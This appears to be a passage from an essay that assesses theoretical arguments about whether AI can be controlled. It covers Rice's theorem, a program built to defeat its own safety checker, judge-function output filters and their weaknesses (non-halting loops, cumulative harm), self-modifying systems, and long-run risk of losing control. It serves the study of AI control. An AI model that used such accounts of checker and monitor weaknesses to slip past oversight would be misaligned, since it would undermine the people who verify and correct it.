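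Yampolskiy reasons that if controlling AI requires solving a problem known to be unsolvable, then nobody can control AI. The inference is valid, but each theorem he borrows concerns a problem in its most general form, and control may need only a special case. He presents the results mainly as quotations and acknowledges that this requires some cherry-picking. He also reports finding no rigorous proof that advanced AI can be controlled, so the lack of a valid impossibility proof doesn't establish that control is possible.

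### What Rice's theorem rules out

The most relevant of these general results is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It concerns any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has that property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain the idea with a program designed to fool its checker:

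1. Suppose a checker can examine any program and always answer "safe" or "unsafe" correctly.
2. Write a robot program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the robot program's own code.
3. If the checker answers "safe", the program drives the robot onto the tram line. If it answers "unsafe", the program parks the robot.
4. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

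The proof shows that every checker misjudges some program, but a different checker may judge that program correctly. An engineer can see that this robot program is designed to misbehave, and the company can decline to install it.

A useful checker can also return "don't know". It can then be right whenever it returns "safe", but it will reject many programs that are in fact safe. The company needs only one good program that passes, not a verdict on every possible program, and its engineers can write that program so that it is easy to check.

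*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also uses general theorems by Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. The same objection applies, because a system can be unpredictable in some respects and still have a speed limit that anyone can verify.

### A program built to be checked

Melo and colleagues propose building AI from parts and operations with proven properties, combining them in ways that preserve those properties. In their simplest design, a separate *judge function* checks an AI model's proposed output before it takes effect. If the judge rejects the output, the system replaces it with one already known to be acceptable.

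For example, a neural network might output a speed for the robot, and a few lines of code might reduce anything above 1.4 metres a second to that limit. Nobody has to understand the network to prove that the program's final output never exceeds the limit. The proof assumes that the network always finishes its calculation, which is true of an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers.

Without such a filter, engineers could in principle verify a fixed network by trying every input, which makes verification decidable. But 64 bits of input already allow about 18 billion billion cases, and a camera image has far more than 64 bits, so trying them all is infeasible.

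The filter has two main weaknesses. First, an agent runs its model in a loop, and the loop may never end even if each step does. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces it to stop. Second, a judge that examines one output at a time can miss harm that builds up over many. For example, it might approve each robot's request to enter a footbridge until fifty robots are on it.

The second weakness is harder to fix, because somebody has to write the judge. A rule such as "no faster than 1.4 metres a second" takes one line, but nobody knows how to write "do nothing that people would regret" as a program. The title of the peer-reviewed version by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, overstates the result. As the earlier version acknowledges, a guarantee that the machine stops makes it decidable whether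 the machine is aligned, but the machine may still be misaligned.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

A program built to be checkable may not stay checkable if it can change its own code. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) agrees with Melo and colleagues that an algorithm can check a single, fixed, finite system, though it might take impossibly long. But he argues that a guarantee for a general AI must also cover whatever it turns itself into.

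His main theorem is about a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the rule preserves that program's safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can predict whether the next version of a program known to be safe will also be safe. This does not hold for every rule that produces the next version, and his own example is an exception. There, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule deletes all but one of its answers. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right.

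The conclusion does hold for other rules. Suppose a safe program becomes unsafe at the next step if and only if some input would make it output the number 7. No algorithm can determine this for every safe program, because it might have to try inputs forever.

The theorem also doesn't cover rules that never make a safe program unsafe. For example, a robot might rewrite its route planner every night but be unable to alter the code that limits its speed. Its behaviour would keep changing, but the speed limit would still hold. Gumbau Mezquita rightly calls such protections sacrifices of generality, because the robot can't rewrite everything. How much a system can do under these restrictions is still an open question, and it matters much more for a general AI than for a parcel robot.

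Gumbau Mezquita also argues that adding supervisors does not help. A supervisor that could check everything about a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The less-changed copies in the lock-in argument face the same regress. But Finnveden and colleagues want a low probability of failure, whereas Gumbau Mezquita's theorem concerns a guaranteed answer for every case. The theorem applies equally to a system that fails one time in ten and one that fails one time in a billion, and he says it doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

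### Control in perpetuity

The Limits to Control group is concerned with more than disobedience. Remmelt defines "fully autonomous AI" as a collection of artificial parts that keeps learning and maintains itself without humans or other living things. It is safe if its effects on its surroundings stay within the range that humans need to survive. Machines that made all their own parts might, for instance, heat or pollute the planet in ways that they could tolerate but people could not.

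The group looks for effects that are both unsafe and beyond a fundamental limit to control. If a self-sustaining AI inevitably produced such effects, its goals would not keep people safe. But defining these effects doesn't establish that any real system would produce them, and the group still hopes to discover impossibility theorems. Its claim is also limited to self-sustaining AI, so it doesn't apply to a delivery fleet that depends on human mechanics, or to any AI that people can still switch off by cutting its supplies.

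Much depends on how long control has to last. Remmelt defines the long term as forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. If the risk of losing control is a constant 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk is about 39 per cent over 500 years and approaches certainty over longer periods. But if the risk is 10 per cent in the first century and halves every century after that, the total never exceeds 20 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could become more stable as it gained experience, which would resemble the second case, but they have no data on whether the risk would keep falling fast enough.
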